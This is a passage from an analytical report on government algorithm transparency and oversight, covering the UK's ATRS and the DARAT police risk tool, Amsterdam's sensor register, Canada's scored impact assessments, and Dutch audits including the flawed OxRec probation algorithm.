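The data section is much more detailed. The forces developed the model using incidents from March 2017 to March 2020 and followed each for a year. The inputs include reports about both people over the previous two years, warnings on police files and missing-person reports. The forces measure further harm by the crimes reported to them, so if a victim is too frightened to call again, her case looks like one in which the abuse stopped. The model may then learn to treat similar cases as safe. The forces list more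 than 40 risks in the last part of the record, but none deals specifically with unreported abuse.

The list is otherwise candid and includes the risk that DARAT could spoil the data needed to update it. If the police protect a woman because DARAT rates her case as high risk, and the protection works, the files will show no further offence. A new model trained on those files could rate similar cases as low risk. Developers usually deal with this by setting some cases aside for comparison, but the forces recognised that this is ethically harder when lives may be in danger. They had no solution yet and said they would need one before using the tool. They did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and the same long list includes delays in importing data.

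A data protection assessment was under way, and the forces planned to assess the algorithm's effects on equality and its wider effects after finishing the design. An ethics committee of academics and members of the public had reviewed the project three times.

A woman who has reported her partner could learn from this that the police may one day combine her answers with both their histories, and that an officer would still decide. She could not find out how often the tool is wrong about people like her, how to challenge her grade, or whether the project is still active. Hampshire County Council's *Risk management, MARAC and Daily MARAC* says that the Hampshire force would adopt a different tool with a similar name, DARA, from April 2026. The DARAT record has no update on how this affects DARAT.

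### What the pilots measured

OPSI reported that ten organisations had piloted the standard, six had published records, and 97% of the suppliers consulted supported it. Pilot participants said that the template made them examine their tools more closely, and that senior leaders paid more attention to algorithmic transparency. These results came from the team running the project and measure only approval and uptake. Nobody checked whether a record had led a public body to make a better decision or correct a faulty tool. The suppliers' support is encouraging, since they might have resisted disclosure, but OPSI did not report how many responded or what they were asked.

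*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the team's own entry in the OECD's case library, warns that the pilots might include too few high-impact tools to demonstrate the benefits for public trust. OPSI left this risk out of its list of challenges. DARAT would have a high impact if the police used it, but they were not using it.

*Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, by Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, provides a view from outside the project team. They interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies in early 2022, while the pilots were running. Interviewees generally favoured transparency but disagreed about how to achieve it. They found it unclear which tools the standard covered, and some worried that it would become paperwork that helped neither the police nor the public. One police interviewee thought that publishing a light version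 early could bring useful feedback and save a lot of work, while others did not want to expose experiments to the public. The sample was small, and because participants volunteered, they may have been more favourable to transparency than their colleagues.

The public engagement exercise found that most people may not want to read the records, but are reassured that experts can read them on their behalf. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, just as people rely on engineers to read the safety report on a bridge. It also justifies having a long second tier, even though it would bore most readers.

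But the reassurance is only deserved if experts read the records and can get something done about what they find. Otherwise, the standard could raise public trust without making any tool safer. Nieuwenhuizen found that neither watchdogs nor oversight authorities in the Netherlands considered the algorithm registers useful. Zilka and colleagues called for research into whether the British records meet the needs of affected people, campaigners and lawyers, and whether they improve the tools. In May 2025, three and a half years after the launch, the team still listed assessing the standard's impact among its aims for the coming year.

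### From voluntary to mandatory

The pilots depended on volunteers. On 6 February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard, and the team began a phased rollout the following month. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out the details.

The requirement to publish records covers ministerial departments, non-ministerial departments such as the National Archives, and arm's-length bodies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. It applied first to sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority. The government recommends but does not require that local councils and other public bodies outside central government publish records.

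The mandate also excludes police forces. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request explained that the police are operationally independent of government. In September 2024, when it was issued, only two police records existed. One was for DARAT, which OPSI used to show what the standard could do, although the police do not have to follow it.

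A department must publish a record if a tool has a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or if it deals with the public directly. The first test covers tools that only sort or score cases for an official. Whether a tool needs a record depends on how the department uses it. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it digitises old archives, but it may need one if it reads application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting could lose out. Models that inform general policy are normally exempt, as is an assistant that summarises officials' meetings. The duty begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage, so DARAT would have been exempt for this reason too.

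The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials treat the full record as if someone had requested it under that law, and leave out whatever they could lawfully withhold, for example on grounds of national security. Usually they should give less detail rather than publish nothing. They may withhold the whole record only in rare cases where they could not confirm that the tool exists. The policy also warns against using commercial confidentiality too broadly, and advises departments to tell suppliers about the standard before those suppliers bid.

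The mandate is an administrative rule with no law behind it. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* objected that it has "no statutory basis" and lets departments interpret the scope and exemptions themselves. The government has some leverage through its control of digital spending, because departments seeking approval for certain high-risk projects must explain how they will meet the standard. But according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that says it will not meet the standard is not automatically refused approval and only has to give its reasons.

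### Slow publication

In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that only eight of 32 bodies said they were always or usually compliant with the standard, according to a later Computer Weekly article. Seven records had been published. The government had announced the mandate only a month earlier, so these figures mostly reflect how little the voluntary scheme had achieved.

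By the end of the year that excuse was less convincing. The Guardian reported that many departments had still not listed their uses of AI, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, accepted that "the public have a right to know" when government uses algorithms on their behalf. The law firm Burges Salmon's article *How is AI being used in UK government* also quotes the department's reply that the standard was now mandatory and that more records would appear shortly. In mid-December the government released records from 14 bodies, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, according to MLex's *Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (2024).

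According to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in March 2025 and concluded that too few departments were reporting openly. The committee asked for an update on compliance within six months. Later that year, when there were 47 records, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly attacked the government's "insouciance".

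The number of records has since grown. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gave a figure of 59 in May 2025, and the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* gave 131. The records cover systems ranging from the Met Office's weather supercomputer to a council tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent.

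The total number of published records does not show how many are missing. The Government Digital Service had asked each organisation to identify all its tools within the scope of the mandate, so it could compare those lists with the published records, but it reported only the records. ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* noted in 2025 that many high-risk systems identified by British civil society groups were still absent. Some of these may belong to bodies outside the mandate, in which case their absence would not breach it.

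Without a law behind it, the standard also depends on continued support within government. In July 2026 the new administration faced questions in the House of Lords about the disbandment of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The team behind the standard had worked in that department.

### Hopes for a global standard

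The British team told OPSI that its template, combined with the best work from elsewhere in the OECD, might eventually become a worldwide standard. The team had discussed aligning policies with officials from several governments, including Estonia's, and the Finnish delivery company Wolt had drawn on the template for its own transparency policy. OPSI likewise wanted shared vocabularies and comparable results.

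Of the 36 OECD countries surveyed for the Outlook 2026, 11 have a law or formal standard on algorithmic transparency. Six of these also have an open register: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The other 25 countries have neither. The share of countries with at least one of the two has risen to 31%, from 21% (seven of 33) in the previous survey.

The data cover January 2023 to December 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part. The American absence matters more, because Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found almost half of the world's active registers there. Many transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act did not yet apply, and the OECD expects scores to rise as they take effect. Since then, Ireland, Sweden and Colombia have issued directives or guidelines, and Japan now requires each ministry to keep a list of its AI systems.

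National rules have spread, but they require different things and so fall short of the alignment OPSI wanted. French law entitles people to an explanation when an algorithm contributes to a decision about them. The British template is for describing a tool in general, while Australian agencies publish statements about their use of AI as a whole. A researcher comparing how the three countries decide on benefits would therefore get a different kind of information from each.

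## Legal duties, impact assessments and audits

The British standard deals mainly with transparency, like most of the initiatives OPSI reviewed in 2023. Some of the others added binding duties or independent checks. Amsterdam made registering sensors a legal duty, Canada required departments to assess automated systems before using them, and the Dutch national auditor tested algorithms itself.

### Amsterdam's Sensor Register

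The Sensor Register is the other full case study in the OECD chapter. It covers devices such as cameras and Wi-Fi counters, not algorithms, though many of the devices feed automated systems. Companies had put cameras in billboards to record how passers-by reacted to advertisements, and had installed sensors in many Dutch cities without telling the local administration. According to Beryl Dreijer, who led the project, Amsterdam had no power to ban sensors from public space, so it tried to make them visible.

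Amsterdam first listed the government's own sensors. In October 2021 the council required companies, research institutions and nonprofits to report theirs too, through Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021). Anyone who places a sensor on a street, a vehicle or a vessel, or in a building open to the public, must notify the city at least five days in advance and state which data it will collect. They must also report when they remove the sensor or change the data it collects. The duty took effect on 1 December 2021, and owners of existing sensors had six more months to comply.

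Amsterdam puts the notifications on an online map that shows each sensor's type and owner and whether it processes personal data (Wray, *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for sensors*, 2021). Sensors that process sensitive data also carry a sticker with their purpose and the map's web address. The city avoided QR codes because someone could tamper with them and send people to a fraudulent page.

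The regulation exempts private individuals, so residents do not have to report smart doorbells. It also exempts sensors that the authorities use to maintain public order or investigate crimes. OPSI mentioned the doorbells but not the second exemption, which matters more to anyone worried about surveillance.

OPSI described difficulties with mobile cameras. It wrote that Google Street View cars and debt collectors' camera cars were not subject to the reporting requirement. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which covers sensors on vehicles and has an explanatory note that mentions mobile ones. A separate problem is that a moving car has no fixed place on the map. Drones more clearly fall outside the regulation, which does not directly cover sensors without a connection to the ground.

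Soon after the first data appeared, people began to phone and email the city about cameras missing from the map, and these reports could prompt the team to visit the site. People could spot the missing cameras by comparing the map with streets they knew. In July 2026, researchers from Erasmus University were doing something similar in Rotterdam, going out with residents to map cameras, according to Gemeente.nu's *Op zoek naar camera’s in Rotterdam* (2026).

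A benefits claimant may be unable to tell from her letter whether an official or a program selected her file. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) explains that the Court found many AI systems missing from the Dutch Algorithm Register by asking organisations what they used.

Passers-by will recognise a camera but probably not a Wi-Fi counter, and seeing either one doesn't tell them what its owner does with the data. OPSI cited San Diego, which installed smart streetlights to gather traffic data. The police then used them hundreds of times, including to investigate people who protested after the murder of George Floyd. A register that listed the streetlights as traffic sensors would have described the devices correctly but misled the public about their use. Such a change might go unreported under Amsterdam's regulation, because owners must report new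 kinds of data but not new uses of the same data.

OPSI expected the University of Amsterdam to evaluate the regulation and the register. The resulting study appears to be *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens* (Janssen, Verboeket and colleagues, 2022), which the city commissioned. It is mainly a legal analysis of what the city may demand from companies, supported by interviews with city and company staff. The researchers did not count the sensors missing from the register.

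Janssen and colleagues expected the duty to bring a "limited improvement" in the protection of fundamental rights. A resident can find a sensor in the register, ask its owner what personal data it holds about her, and complain to the data protection authority, which can impose large fines. But few people have the time and knowledge to do this, and individual requests seldom reveal much about what a company really does. They therefore advised the city to consider funding organisations that could file many requests and compare the answers.

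The register also depends on enforcement and upkeep. The city can order an owner to comply and attach a financial penalty. A legal duty gets more sensors onto the map, but their entries must also be kept accurate. The City of Amsterdam's *iot api*, the documentation for the register's software, notes that the notification form gave no immediate warning of mistakes and that owners could not edit their own entries.

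### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies earlier, while a department can still change or abandon a system. The Treasury Board Secretariat issued the directive in 2019, and OPSI used it as a case study in its primer that year. A department that plans to automate all or part of a decision must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines the department's duties.

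Under the rules in force in 2024, each answer about risk carried points, which added up to a raw impact score. The risk questions covered, for example, whether the people affected were particularly vulnerable, how long the effects would last and whether the department could reverse them. A second set of questions dealt with precautions, such as consulting experts, testing data for bias and giving people a way to challenge a decision. A department that earned at least 80% of the points available for precautions could deduct 15% from its raw score, while a department that earned less could deduct nothing.

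The impact level depended on the final score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores up to 25% fell into Level I, up to 50% into Level II, up to 75% into Level III, and anything higher into Level IV. From Level II upward, the department needed an expert review. At Levels I and II the system could decide without an official's direct involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human had to make the final decision. A Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

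Suppose that the housing office from the earlier example were a Canadian federal department. Its fraud program has a raw score of 56 out of 100, which is Level III. The office earns 32 of 40 points for precautions, exactly 80%, and so deducts 15% of 56:

56 − (0.15 × 56) = 56 − 8.4 = 47.6

The program is now in Level II, so the office may let it suspend payments without an official making the final decision. If the office had received 31 points instead of 32, it would have had only 77.5%, the score would have stayed at 56, and an official would have had to make the final decision.

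A sharp threshold like this gives a department a reason to look for one more point. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, and many of the questions about precautions cover only whether a procedure exists, not its results. It can earn points for testing its data for bias even if the test later reveals a serious problem. The potential harm to a claimant whose rent support stops is the same at a score of 47.6 as at 56, so it is questionable whether good paperwork should be enough to remove the official from the decision.

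The scheme still has an advantage over a transparency record, because a high score has consequences. A British department can accurately describe a dangerous system in its record and keep using it, whereas an equally honest Canadian assessment would have involved a reviewer, an official and perhaps a committee of ministers. Departments also had to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders could dispute the answers. However, the directive did not cover systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020, which may be the ones that have gone longest without review.

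According to the OECD chapter, the Canadian assessment inspired similar tools in Mexico and Uruguay. The Dutch interior ministry's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment instead guides a discussion among people from several disciplines about the risks to human rights and the measures to take. A discussion is harder to manipulate than a score, but its outcome is also harder to tie to fixed duties.

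### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit set out to check what organisations actually did, whereas an impact assessment records what a department expects. In 2021 it published a framework for judging algorithms, developed with experts inside and outside central government. The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). The government had no comparable set of basic requirements at the time.

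A year later the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms. It published the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer. For each algorithm, the auditors answered every question in the framework and scored how well the organisation limited the risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) summarises the results, and its press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), names the three that passed.

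| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking social assistance | Met all requirements |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
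| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Inadequate IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Inadequate IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Several failures, including unclear responsibilities |
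| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Several failures, including no independent check of results |

Many of the failures came from ordinary management problems. None of the six organisations that failed knew exactly which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an unauthorised person might have altered or leaked the data. The migration directorate and the identity office had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not verify for itself that its software assessed photographs correctly, so it might not have found out if, for example, the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often.

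Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees or programs that match two sets of data. Four of these made some decisions automatically. The Enterprise Agency's program compared a business's claim with information such as its tax returns, and approved low-risk claims without an official looking at them. The two complex systems, used by the police and the identity office, only supported staff. A register or law limited to advanced AI could therefore exclude the programs that affect people most directly.

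The result OPSI reported, "six (67%)", applies only to the algorithms the Court audited. The Court had deliberately chosen algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, and it warned that the selection did not represent the government as a whole. It found that the organisations lacked controls that would prevent errors or bring them to light. It did not find that the six algorithms were producing wrong decisions, but without adequate controls their owners have little basis for saying that the results are correct.

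The Netherlands Court of Audit's work is still much stronger evidence than the self-descriptions in OPSI's library. The auditors set the criteria, chose the systems and named the organisations that fell short, which makes "audit washing" much less likely. But they could not fix the problems themselves, and the Court addressed its recommendations to ministers. The state secretary for digitisation acted immediately, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and asked the responsible minister to press them to deal with the risks.

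The Court also looked at the effects of switching an algorithm off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. In this case the auditors took those drawbacks into account, although OPSI had worried that auditors discourage officials from trying new things.

### Errors in the probation service

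A later inspection examined the calculations more closely. In February 2026, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security criticised OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service used to estimate how likely someone was to reoffend, NL Times reported in *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Probation staff used the algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges relied on the resulting reports when sentencing and considering early release.

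Inspectors found that the probation service had swapped two formulas since 2018, one for people with convictions and the other for suspects. OxRec also handled drug use incorrectly, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the system was wrong 20% of the time, which would mean about 8,800 cases a year. In most cases it underestimated the risk, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems.

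The service stopped using the algorithms. Its director, Jessica Westerik, thought it very unlikely that anyone had left prison too early or received a longer sentence because of the errors, but could not rule it out.

OxRec was publicly known, and researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that its use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. Westerik said the service had taken the warning very seriously but considered neighbourhood and income to be scientifically supported factors. Press coverage of the inspection did not mention whether the national Algorithm Register listed the tools. An entry might have prompted more questions about the postcodes or the Swedish data, since a good description would include both. It would probably not have exposed the swapped formulas, because the service would have described the formulas it believed it was using. Only someone who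 compared the description with the working system could have noticed the difference.

This case is the best argument in OPSI's field for examining algorithms after they enter use. The design could have passed an assessment in 2018 and been published in a register while the service went on applying the wrong formula to people.

### How common these controls are

The OECD found that all 36 countries in its Digital Government Outlook have at least one safeguard for AI in government, but only 14 require a risk assessment before use. Twelve have internal review committees, and 11 carry out audits afterwards. Only eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. The figures don't show how many systems each safeguard covers or how thorough it is.

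By this count, audits are as common as formal transparency rules, which 11 countries also have. OPSI found that transparency was common and auditing scarce, perhaps partly because it compared transparency measures that governments had announced with audits that they required.

OPSI expected the EU's AI Act to change this, and the version adopted in 2024 contains duties for public bodies. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, a public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but this may no longer apply because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. For high-risk systems already in use, the Act as adopted gave public authorities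 until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Some of the Dutch cases will also stay out of public view despite these duties. Simple decision trees and data-matching programs may not count as AI under the Act. Law enforcement and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section of the database that the public cannot see, and a tool for predicting reoffending would probably be registered there.
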